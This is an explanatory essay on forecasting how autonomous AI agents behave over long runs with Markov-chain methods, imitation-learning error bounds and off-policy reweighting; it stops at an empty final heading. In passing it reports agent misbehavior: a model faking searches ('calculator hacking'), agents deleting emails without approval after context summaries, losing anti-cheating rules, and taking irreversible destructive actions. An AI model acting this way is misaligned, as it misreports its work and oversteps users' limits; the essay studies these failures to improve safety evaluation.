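# Estimating how autonomous AI agents behave over long runs

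## An agent's run as a random process

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and some tools, carries out the action the model writes (such as a search, a file edit or an email), adds the result to the text the model reads, and calls the model again. A *run* is one continuous operation of an agent, from start to end or reset. Runs can now last for hours, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

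An agent's run is a random process because the model samples each action from a probability distribution and nobody can fully predict what the tools will return. Two runs of the same agent on the same task therefore usually diverge. For more than a century, mathematicians have worked out how much time such processes spend in each state and how long they take to reach it. Their methods offer a way to estimate, from short observations, how an agent will behave over a run far longer than any test.

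### What a test averages over

In a single-turn test, the tester collects a set of situations, has the model respond once to each, and counts the bad responses. If r(s) is the chance of a bad response in situation s, and μ(s) is the share of the test set that s makes up, the test measures the sum of μ(s)·r(s) over all situations. In deployment, the corresponding sum adds up d(s)·r(s), where d(s) is the share of its steps that the agent spends in situation s. The two sums can be far apart even when the model, and therefore r(s), is the same in the test and in deployment.

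The tester chooses μ, but d results from the agent's own earlier actions. For example, an agent that breaks its build at step 300 faces a broken build at step 301, even if the test set contained no broken builds.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI address half of this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They describe ordinary test prompts as coming from "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", so they instead take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. This replaces the tester's μ with the situations that the old model led to. They call this method a single-turn approximation.

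In chat, the borrowed situations caused little error. When Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4, their worst error was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is evidence against worrying too much about d. But a chat user writes every other message and keeps bringing the conversation back to their own concerns. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a row has much more influence over what it faces next, so I would not expect the error from borrowed situations to stay as small for agents.

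*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested an agent against an automated attacker in 180 scenarios, once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten. With the longer limit, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80.0% in the scenarios about instability over long interactions. Part of that rise is expected even if every turn is equally risky, because ten turns give more chances for a failure than four. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites multi-turn simulations as evidence that single-turn tests can substantially underestimate risk, because harmful intent and persuasion may only show over a sequence of exchanges.

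### States, chains and a worked example

Any claim about d requires a description of how a run moves from one step to the next. The *state* of a run is everything that affects what the agent does next, or a coarse label for it. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The table P lists them, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. These probabilities define a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state.

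The standard textbook, Levin and Peres's *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, begins with a frog that hops between two lily pads. An agent can be modeled the same way, with two states, on task and off task. Suppose that at each step an agent on task goes off task with chance a = 1/10,000 (the *entry rate*), and an agent off task returns with chance b = 1/100,000 (the *exit rate*). These numbers are illustrative.

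Let x be the chance that the agent is off task now. One step later that chance is x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a: the agent was off task and stayed there, or was on task and left. The two sides balance when x·b = (1 − x)·a, which gives

x = a/(a + b) = 10/11, or about 91%.

The average lengths of the stretches on and off task give the same answer. A stretch on task lasts 10,000 steps on average and a stretch off task lasts 100,000, so the agent is off task for 100,000 of every 110,000 steps.

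The pair (9% on task, 91% off task) is the chain's *stationary distribution*, the set of shares that one more step leaves unchanged. It satisfies π = πP, where π is the list of shares. A chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution if the process can eventually get from every state to every other. For the chances at step t to converge to π, the chain must also have no fixed cycle. A process that strictly alternates between two states spends half its time in each, but its position at step one million still depends on where it started. The transition probabilities must also stay the same throughout the run. If an operator swaps the model or widens its permissions halfway, the old π no longer applies.

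An *absorbing state* is one that the process never leaves, such as a finished task or leaked data. If b is zero, the off-task state is absorbing and its long-run share is 100%. A chain with two absorbing states, such as success and failure, has many stationary distributions, and its long-run outcome depends on the starting state and on chance.

### How long the long run takes

An agent normally starts on task, and it takes a while to get anywhere near 91%. Each step multiplies the gap between the present chance and the stationary one by 1 − a − b = 0.99989. This number is the chain's *second eigenvalue*, which sets how fast the influence of the start fades; near 1 means slowly. From an on-task start, the chance of being off task at step t is therefore

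a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t].

At step 50 this is about 0.5%.

The usual measure of closeness is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. With two states, it is the difference between the two off-task chances. The *mixing time* is the number of steps until that distance is at most 1/4, counted from the worst possible start. Here the worst start is on task, where the distance begins at 0.91, halves about every 6,300 steps, and reaches 1/4 after about 11,700 steps. The 1/4 threshold is a convention, and the off-task chance at that point is still only 66%.

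An operator wants to know the *finite-run share*, the expected fraction of a run of given length that the agent spends in a state, rather than the chance that it is in that state at step t. The share averages over all the steps, including the early ones when the agent was probably still on task, so in this example it lags behind the chance at step t.

| Length of run (steps) | Chance of being off task at the end | Finite-run share off task |
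|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 36% |
| 50,000 | 90.5% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.9% | 90.1% |

The stationary share is therefore off by a factor of about two and a half as a forecast for a run of 10,000 steps, because it describes runs much longer than the mixing time.

If we change only the exit rate, to 1/100, the long-run share of time off task falls from 91% to 1%, but the chance of being off task at step 50 barely changes, from 0.5% to 0.4%. A tester who watches 50-step runs that begin on task therefore learns the entry rate but almost nothing about the exit rate, which is the only difference between the two agents. To measure the exit rate, the tester has to start some runs off task or watch longer runs.

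Resets matter for a similar reason. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats a task that ends and starts over as one endless process, and proves that this process has a unique stationary distribution as long as the average length of an episode is finite. For the example agent, a reset to on task every 10,000 steps makes the long-run off-task share 36%, the finite-run share from the table. A reset every 50 steps makes it 0.24%. (With resets on a strict timetable the process has a fixed cycle, so the chance of being off task keeps climbing to 61% and dropping back to zero. The share of time still settles.)

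### What belongs in the state

An agent's state includes everything that affects what it does next, which is much more than the latest message. *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose language model observes the physical world only through text reports and chooses its next subgoal from the history of those reports. Because a different history can change the agent's choice and a different world can change the result, the state has to include both.

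A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long run fills the window, the surrounding program typically replaces the history with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. After the summary, when prompted only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the user's condition (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). A label such as "cleaning the inbox, just after a summary" doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

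Losses of this kind also build up. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agents kept their progress because it was in files they could reread, while the rules existed only in the context. If the state doesn't include which rules survive, the transition probabilities appear to drift during the run, which breaks the condition that they stay the same.

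Memory files belong in the state because they can affect an agent's behavior long after they are written. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that something an agent writes to memory can have no effect until a later task activates it. Two runs can look identical for a thousand steps and then differ at the next because only one of them has a certain note in memory from the first day.

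The state should also include the environment, partly because some changes to the environment are permanent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. One agent deleted the installed packages of its own environment. After that, there may be no sequence of ordinary steps that leads back to the earlier state, which makes it doubtful to assume that every state can be reached from every other.

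### Why a label needs testing

Using the entire history as the state would leave nothing out. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the full history is always valid as a state but grows with the length of the run. Because a growing history never repeats, the run never visits the same state twice, and there is no long-run share of time to estimate.

Numerical estimates therefore require coarse labels. For example, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gave every tool call in ten simulated worlds an action label and counted how often each action followed another, keeping only pairs whose first action occurred at least 20 times.

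Counting always produces a table of transition probabilities, even when the labels don't form a Markov chain. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the exact condition for them to form one, called *lumpability*, which goes back to Kemeny and Snell in 1960. This condition requires all the detailed states under one label to have the same chances of moving to each of the other labels. *The Critical Horizon* calls this a modeling choice because one can in principle define the labels so that the condition holds, but nobody knows a real agent's detailed states well enough to do that. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of what goes wrong, in which merging just two states makes the outcome of the next action depend on the action before it.

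The on-task/off-task agent can fail in the same way. Suppose that off task is really two conditions. Nine times out of ten, an agent that goes off task is distracted and returns with probability 1/100 per step. One time in ten, it is entrenched and returns with probability 1/1,000,000 per step. The average off-task spell still lasts about 100,000 steps and the long-run share is still 91%, so the two-state chain looks right. But the chance of being off task at step 10,000 is about 10%, where the two-state chain predicts 61%. Treating off task as a single state can therefore give the correct long-run share but a badly wrong forecast for runs of practical length.

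A mistake like this can be detected in the data. In the split example, an agent that has just gone off task has a 0.9% chance of returning at the next step. If it was already off task a step earlier, that chance is about 0.001%, averaged over a long run. If the label were Markov, the two chances would be equal.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) made this type of comparison on conversations, measuring how much an earlier turn changes the chance that a model shows some behavior again. The most recent turn had by far the largest influence. The effect dropped sharply for turns two and three back but did not vanish, and the paper recommends considering several preceding turns. A label built from one turn is therefore only an approximation, though perhaps a decent one.

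*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents software for such checks. The software groups the steps of recorded runs into clusters, uses the clusters as labels, and estimates the transition probabilities. It then tests whether a model that also uses the previous label fits better, after a penalty for the extra parameters. It also compares predicted and observed *first-passage times*, the number of steps until a run first reaches a given state, here success. On seven sets of controlled traces, with half of each set held back for testing, the predicted chance of success by a given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. The paper leaves raw traces from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, to future work.

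## Learners trained by imitation: how rare situations come to fill a long run

Self-driving vehicles gave the first clear example of a system whose own actions lead it away from the situations it was trained on. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle, recorded camera images and his steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, treats this as the founding work of *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The system's *policy* is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met.

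Bagnell describes a simplified version in which a linear predictor steers a car in a video game and quickly drives it off the road. This happens because the predictor sooner or later steers a little differently from the human driver it was trained on. That takes the car off the center of the road, where the images look unlike most of the training images and further errors are more likely. Those errors take the car to the edge of the road, which the human driver almost never visited. Neither a weak model nor overfitting explains the crashes, because the predictor is accurate enough on the human driver's images and its errors on held-out images are close to its errors on the training images.

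Pomerleau warned in his paper that a network will "perform poorly" if its training examples don't cover the conditions it is likely to encounter. The lecture *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm* quotes this passage.

### From one mistake to many

Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy's action differs from the expert's in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as εT², even though an error rate of ε over T steps would give only about εT mistakes. Sokolov (2018) goes through the proof in *Behavioral Cloning*, a university lecture.

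If the policy has matched the expert at every step before step t, it is still in a situation the expert could have reached, and the only extra cost comes from the chance of a mistake at step t. If it has already made a mistake, it could be anywhere, so the proof assumes the maximum cost of 1. The chance of an earlier mistake is at most the sum of the error rates at the earlier steps. If the error rate is ε at every step, that sum is about εt, and adding it up over all T steps gives about εT²/2. If the errors are concentrated at the start, where each can affect the most later steps, the total can reach εT².

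Their worst case has three situations, which one can picture as a junction, a good road and a bad road. The expert spends one step at the junction, turns onto the good road and stays there. The learner behaves perfectly on the good road but takes the wrong turn at the junction with probability εT. Because the junction is only one of the expert's T steps, the learner's average error in the expert's situations is εT × 1/T = ε. The learner always does the wrong thing on the bad road, but this adds nothing to the measured error because the expert never goes there. With ε = 1/10,000 and T = 1,000, the learner takes the wrong turn in a tenth of runs, and all thousand steps of those runs are wrong. The expected number of wrong steps per run is therefore 100, whereas multiplying the measured error by the number of steps gives εT = 0.1.

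The growth can't stay quadratic forever, since a run of T steps contains at most T bad ones. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows what happens instead. A program labels a sequence of items one at a time, using its previous label as a clue. In training, the previous label is always correct, and the program errs with probability ε. Suppose that the true label never changes and that the program repeats its previous label except with probability ε, when it switches. After a wrong label, it keeps giving wrong labels until the next switch. This is a two-state Markov chain whose entry rate and exit rate are both ε. For ε = 1/1,000, the expected number of errors is:

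| Length of sequence | ε times the length | Expected errors | Share of items wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 47.5% |

Growth is roughly quadratic while the sequence is much shorter than 1/ε, and then the share levels off at the stationary value of one half. The quadratic bound therefore describes the early part of the approach to the stationary distribution. (The on-task/off-task agent starts in the same way: its 0.24% share after 50 steps is about half the entry rate times the number of steps.)

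For a long-running agent, T can be shorter than the full run. Bagnell recommends reading it as an effective horizon, such as the mixing time or how long one mistake can still have consequences. An agent that runs for a million steps but starts afresh every 500 has an effective horizon of at most 500 steps.

### The average-stay rule

In the labeling example, the long-run share of errors is one half whatever the value of ε. A program with ε = 1/1,000,000 makes errors a thousand times less often than one with ε = 1/1,000, but each error lasts a thousand times longer. A general rule explains this. Suppose that a run enters some state n times, where n is large. Its total time in the state is about n times the average stay. The total length of the run is about n times the average time from one entry to the next. Dividing one by the other gives

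long-run share = average stay ÷ average time from one entry to the next.

In the labeling example, the average stay is 1/ε and the average time between entries is 2/ε. The rule requires only that the run keeps returning to the state and that both averages converge. It is useful for coarse labels because the state does not need to have the Markov property.

A state that the agent rarely enters can take up most of a long run if the agent also rarely leaves it. Training does little to prevent this, because a training loss weights each state by its share of the training data. Suppose an expert enters an awkward state once in 100,000 steps and leaves it after two steps on average, so the state makes up 0.002% of the expert's steps. One learner copies the expert exactly. A second learner differs only in the awkward state, which it leaves with a probability of 1/100,000 per step. The two learners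 can disagree on at most 0.002% of the expert's steps, but in the long run the first spends 0.002% of its time in the awkward state and the second spends half.

The entry rate is also poorly determined, because a training set of a million steps contains only about ten entries into that state. A learner that enters it three times as often would score almost the same on a test of its average error. If the average stay is 100,000 steps, tripling the entry rate raises the long-run share of time spent in that state from 50% to 75%.

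These are long-run shares, and resets lower them as they did for the on-task/off-task agent. If the agent enters the awkward state once per 100,000 steps on average and is reset every 1,000 steps, about 99% of runs never reach that state.

### Training on the learner's own situations

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what the expert would do in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

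1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations. The expert's answers go into the data but do not control the run.
4. Add the new examples to all the old ones, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the steering to imitate. Under behavior cloning, training on more laps of human driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. According to Bagnell, the cloned driver fell about three to four times a lap. The driver trained with DAgger, which added about 1,000 examples per round, almost never fell after five rounds and never fell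 after fifteen.

Their second test, on the platform game Super Mario Bros., fits the average-stay rule closely. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned player sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and often stayed there, because it had no examples of what to do. DAgger's training data included such situations, and its player learned to get free. The best DAgger player covered an average of 3,030 units of distance per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

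DAgger scored 3,030 when the expert took some of the actions during the early rounds, and slightly less, 2,980, when the learner controlled every action after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the second score was lower because the early data contained so many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

A third test, on reading handwritten words, shows when compounding hardly matters. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as a clue, which was always correct in training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The classifier's input was mostly the image of the letter and included little of its own past output, so an error had little influence on what followed. An agent working in a directory full of its own files is more like the kart driver, because its earlier actions shape much of what it sees.

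The strength of DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues note that this happens when the Markov chain under the expert's control mixes rapidly. If a wrong action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the quadratic one.

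DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the learner reaches, and a policy class that contains a good policy. Bagnell reports that a drone trained with it flew through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Its crashes came largely from its narrow field of view and lack of memory. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Correcting the learner in the situations it reaches does not help if the information it acts on leaves out something important.

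Modern language models get part of this remedy from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions. But this training covers only situations that arise within a training episode. If episodes last a few hundred steps and the deployed run lasts a hundred thousand, most situations late in the run can still be new to the model.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

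The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Starting from the number of recorded runs instead gives a different result. Suppose there are N candidate policies, including the expert's own, and the expert never acts at random. The learner has n complete recordings of the expert and picks a candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of every recording.

If a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction δ of runs, the chance that it agrees with all n recordings is (1 − δ)^n, which is at most e^(−δn). With N candidates, the chance that any candidate departing this often agrees with every recording is therefore at most N·e^(−δn). Setting this bound to 5% gives δ = ln(20N)/n, so with 95% confidence the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most that fraction of runs. For a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, the fraction is 1.7%.

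The formula does not include the length of the run, so the same 1.7% holds for runs of 100 steps and of 100,000, provided that the recordings are equally long. If each run counts as a success or a failure, there is no horizon penalty. If losses add up step by step, the extra loss is at most δT, which grows in proportion to T.

This is consistent with the worst-case example, in which an ε of 1/10,000 over 1,000 steps meant a wrong turn in 10% of runs. In that example, 1,000 recordings contain 1,000 examples of the right turn, so a learner that fits them well would take the wrong turn in fewer than 10% of runs. Longer recordings contain more labeled steps, so for a fixed number of recordings the error rate per step can fall as T grows, which cancels one of the two factors of T.

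But the guarantee requires one policy to serve for the whole run. If the right action can differ arbitrarily from one step number to the next, the number of candidate policies, N, grows exponentially with T, so ln(20N) grows in proportion to T and the loss is quadratic again. No learner can avoid this growth in that case, even if it can ask the expert about the situations it visits. The guarantee is also generally weaker when the expert sometimes acts at random. Finally, the recordings must be as long as the deployed runs, and few people have thousands of complete recordings of an expert doing a month of work.

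The expert's policy must also be among those the learner can choose from. A model that copies human work usually cannot represent everything that went into the human's choices. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies such learners. It treats the mismatch between the situations the expert faced and those the learner faces as a weakness of learning from recordings alone, and examines which starting situations are best for training the learner interactively.

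The quadratic bound describes a worst case that a low per-step error rate doesn't rule out, and it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Even where the horizon penalty disappears, the argument limits only how many runs depart from the expert's path, not how long they stay off it.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model's first stage of training is a form of behavior cloning. The model learns to predict each word of human-written text from the preceding words, which are also human-written. When it generates text, more and more of the preceding words are its own. Sokolov equates behavior cloning with what machine translation researchers call *teacher forcing*, and mentions the hypothesis that it contributes to hallucinations.

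In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own errors make further errors more likely. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

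Some decline is inevitable, because a model that is right with probability p at every step completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. With p = 0.99, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns also fell, even when they judged each turn only by whether the model updated its previous total correctly.

To test whether the growing context alone could explain this, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The context was equally long in every condition, so the errors caused the drop. Larger models coped better with long contexts but remained susceptible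 to errors in them.

The history of errors is therefore part of the state, but how much it changes the long-run share of errors depends on how strongly it affects later turns. If a model errs 1% of the time after a correct turn and 30% of the time after a wrong one, the long-run share of errors is only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.70), or 1.4%. For the share to reach 50%, the error rate after a wrong turn would have to be 99%. In this simple chain, however, the error rate depends only on the latest turn, while Sinha and colleagues varied the errors across the whole history. If each new error also raises the chance of later ones, errors can build up faster than the simple chain predicts.

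They also found that Qwen3 models with *thinking* enabled, which write out their reasoning before answering, were an important exception. These models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the context also helped models without thinking, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

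Other experiments suggest that thinking is not a general cure. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two incorrect attempts at solving it, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. The eight tasks covered mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The problems were ones that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Incorrect attempts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics tasks, and by more on some of the others. The Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24, had the largest set of problems, 653:

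| Model | No earlier attempt | One incorrect attempt | Two incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 57% | 57% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 42% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 43% | 25% |

Solutions in this game have a tree structure, so Cheng and colleagues could measure how closely a new solution resembled the incorrect one. Models that had seen an incorrect attempt produced solutions more similar to it than models that started fresh. Telling them that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had itself recognized the mistake, the Nemotron models matched or exceeded their normal accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B was still much less accurate than normal.

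The two results probably differ because of what each task makes the model read. Thinking models could ignore their earlier answers in the running-total task, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models had to study an incorrect attempt at the problem they were solving. An agent repairing its own broken code is in the same situation as Cheng and colleagues' models, since it can't fix the code without reading it.

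Stronger models were less affected. On 13 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one incorrect attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. On ten problems from AIME 2024, neither lost more than one percentage point. These samples are small. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the effect may well be smaller in current agents.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a loop in which GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own latest answer. Accuracy declined from round to round, whereas taking a majority vote over independent answers steadily improved it. For a given problem this loop is a Markov chain, because each new answer depends only on the previous one. In the table above, GPT-OSS-20B turns an incorrect attempt at the Game of 24 into a correct solution 42% of the time, which is a rough estimate of how often the loop would leave a wrong answer.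 Starting fresh, the model fails 22% of the time. In the long run, repeated revision does worse than that if each revision turns more than about 12% of correct answers into wrong ones, since 0.12/(0.12 + 0.42) is about 22%. This assumes that the model responds to its own errors as it does to other models' and that all problems are equally hard, neither of which is quite true. Even so, the calculation shows that the missing number to measure is how often revision turns a right answer into a wrong one.

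### Estimating a new agent's long run from an old agent's logs

An operator about to replace one agent with another often has plenty of logs from the old one. These logs show how long the old agent spent in each state, but the new agent will spend its time differently. The operator can correct for this difference without running the new agent.

Suppose an agent is either working or stuck on a failing command. When it is working, it has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each step. When the old agent is stuck, it asks for help on 10% of steps, which gets it working again, and otherwise retries the command. The new agent asks for help on only 1% of steps when stuck. Over a long run, the old agent is stuck for 1/11 of its steps, or about 9%, and the new agent will be stuck for half.

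The traditional correction, *importance sampling*, weights each logged run by the new agent's probability of taking those actions divided by the old agent's. This weight is the product of one ratio per step. Each retry has a ratio of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so a stretch of 100 retries gets a weight of 1.1^100, or about 13,800. That weight is correct, because about 37% of the new agent's stuck stretches will include at least 100 retries, compared with only one in 38,000 of the old agent's. An estimate from a few thousand logged stretches will therefore probably include none this long and be too low, or include one that dominates the result. The problem gets worse over longer runs, and Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, note that the variance of such an estimate can be unbounded for infinitely long runs.

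Liu and colleagues instead estimate a single ratio for each state: the new agent's long-run share of time there divided by the old agent's. With w(s) for this ratio, one can find it from the fact that a stationary distribution has to balance. In the two-state example, the weighted flow from working to stuck must equal the weighted flow back:

- Of all logged steps, 0.91% go from working to stuck. Their weighted flow is 0.91% × w(working).
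- Another 0.91% go from stuck to working, each through a request for help. The new agent asks a tenth as often, so the weighted flow is 0.91% × 0.1 × w(stuck).

So w(stuck) is ten times w(working). The weighted shares must add up to 1, so w(stuck) is 5.5 and w(working) is 0.55. Multiplying the old agent's 9% by 5.5 gives the new agent's 50%. Each logged step needs only one correction, for the action taken, so this method doesn't multiply corrections along the run, and the log doesn't have to include a stretch of 100 retries.

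With many states, nobody can solve the balance equations by hand or even list them. Liu and colleagues train a function to estimate w by minimizing the largest imbalance measured by any function in a chosen set. For one standard family of these measuring functions, they derive a formula for the largest imbalance.

To use this method, the analyst must know or estimate how likely each agent is to take each logged action. To estimate this for the new agent, the analyst can have it respond to the logged situations, as OpenAI did with old conversations. The state must include enough information for the balance equations to hold, and the environment must respond to the new agent as it did to the old. Above all, the old agent must have visited every state where the new one will spend its time, and must sometimes have taken the actions that the new one will take there. If the old agent always asked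 for help by the fifth retry, the logs contain no sixth retry. If the hundredth retry fills the disk or locks the account, the analyst cannot learn this by reweighting those logs.

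## Language models treated as Markov chains: a theorem and a measurement

Any estimate of an agent's long-run behavior depends on the choice of states. A language model running on its own is always a Markov chain if each state is the entire text in the context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models as Markov chains*, proved that this chain has a unique stationary distribution, but it has so many states that nobody can calculate that distribution for a real model. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, instead treated each complete answer as one state, which left few enough states to count the moves between them.

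### Every context window as a state

A model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Let T be the number of tokens in its vocabulary and K the number that fit in its context window. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, and the surrounding program samples one and adds it to the end of the window. If the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The next window therefore depends only on the current window and chance.

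The latest token alone would not work as a state, because a transformer, the design behind most language models, computes each prediction from the whole preceding sequence (Sagawa, 2026, *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*).

Zekri and colleagues illustrate the construction with a toy model that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are two windows of one token, four of two tokens and eight of three, so the chain has 14 states. From 011, the chain can move only to 110 or 111. For a large vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, the number of states is slightly more than T^K. If T and K are both 100,000, that is about 10^500,000.

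Ordinary sampling gives every token a nonzero chance. From any window, the model can therefore produce any full window in exactly K steps, so every full window can be reached from every other. The chain has no fixed cycle, because a window made of one repeated token can be followed by itself. Shorter windows occur only at the start, so their long-run share is zero. The probabilities of the windows therefore converge to the same stationary distribution whatever the prompt was.

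The proof also limits how long this can take. Let ε be the smallest chance, over all pairs of full windows, of getting from the first to the second in exactly K steps. For a given target window and number of steps, let *high* and *low* be the model's highest and lowest chances of being at the target after that many steps, over all starting windows. Now suppose the model first writes K more tokens. Wherever it begins, it has a chance of at least ε of reaching the starting window that gives *high*, and at least ε of reaching the one that gives *low*. The highest chance is now at most (1 − ε)·high + ε·low and the lowest is at least (1 − ε)·low + ε·high, so the gap between them shrinks to at most 1 − 2ε times its former size.

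This happens once every K tokens, with one round set aside for filling the window. After n tokens, the chance of being at any particular window therefore differs from that window's stationary share by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down.

### Temperature and the speed of mixing

Operators can change the speed of convergence by adjusting the sampling *temperature*, τ. The model gives each token a score s, and the program samples tokens with probabilities proportional to e^(s/τ). Changing the temperature from 1 to τ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/τ. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token at temperature 1 is about 32 times less likely at temperature 2 and 10^15 times less likely at temperature 0.2.

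Exit rates often depend on such unlikely tokens. If a model can leave a repetitive passage only by choosing that one token, it stays for about 1,000 steps on average at temperature 1, about 33 at temperature 2, and about 10^15 at temperature 0.2. Zekri and colleagues' toy model shows the same pattern, converging after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but not within a million steps at temperature 0.2. At low temperatures, a chain with a unique stationary distribution can still behave, for any run of practical length, as if it had several absorbing states.

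In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in blanks in a text. They repeatedly removed the token at a random position and had the model sample a replacement. With RoBERTa, they started two chains from unrelated passages, changed the same position in both at each step, and made the replacements agree as often as the probabilities allowed. Once the two texts are identical, the starting passage no longer matters. At temperatures above about 1.5 to 2, the texts merged quickly. Below that, they usually failed to merge within 10,000 steps. This threshold was higher for longer texts.

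At temperature 1, BERT often stayed close to one text for a long time. Sana and colleagues found 17 of these long stays, or traps, in 30 chains of 10,000 steps. The traps lasted 671 steps on average. In the longest, which lasted 4,950 steps, the text was a row of 15 periods. Another lasted 650 steps at an ordinary phrase about the theme song for *Jesus Christ Superstar*. In 13 of the 17 traps, at least one token was not the model's most probable token for its position, but the surrounding tokens kept the text from changing much. Checking for such tokens is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a text is about to change.

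Sana and colleagues also proved two bounds on the mixing time, but both were far from what they observed. Their condition that guarantees fast mixing requires a temperature above 10 for BERT, although mixing was already fast at around 1.5. Their lower bound, applied to the row of periods, was about 0.014 steps.

### The theorem applied to a real model

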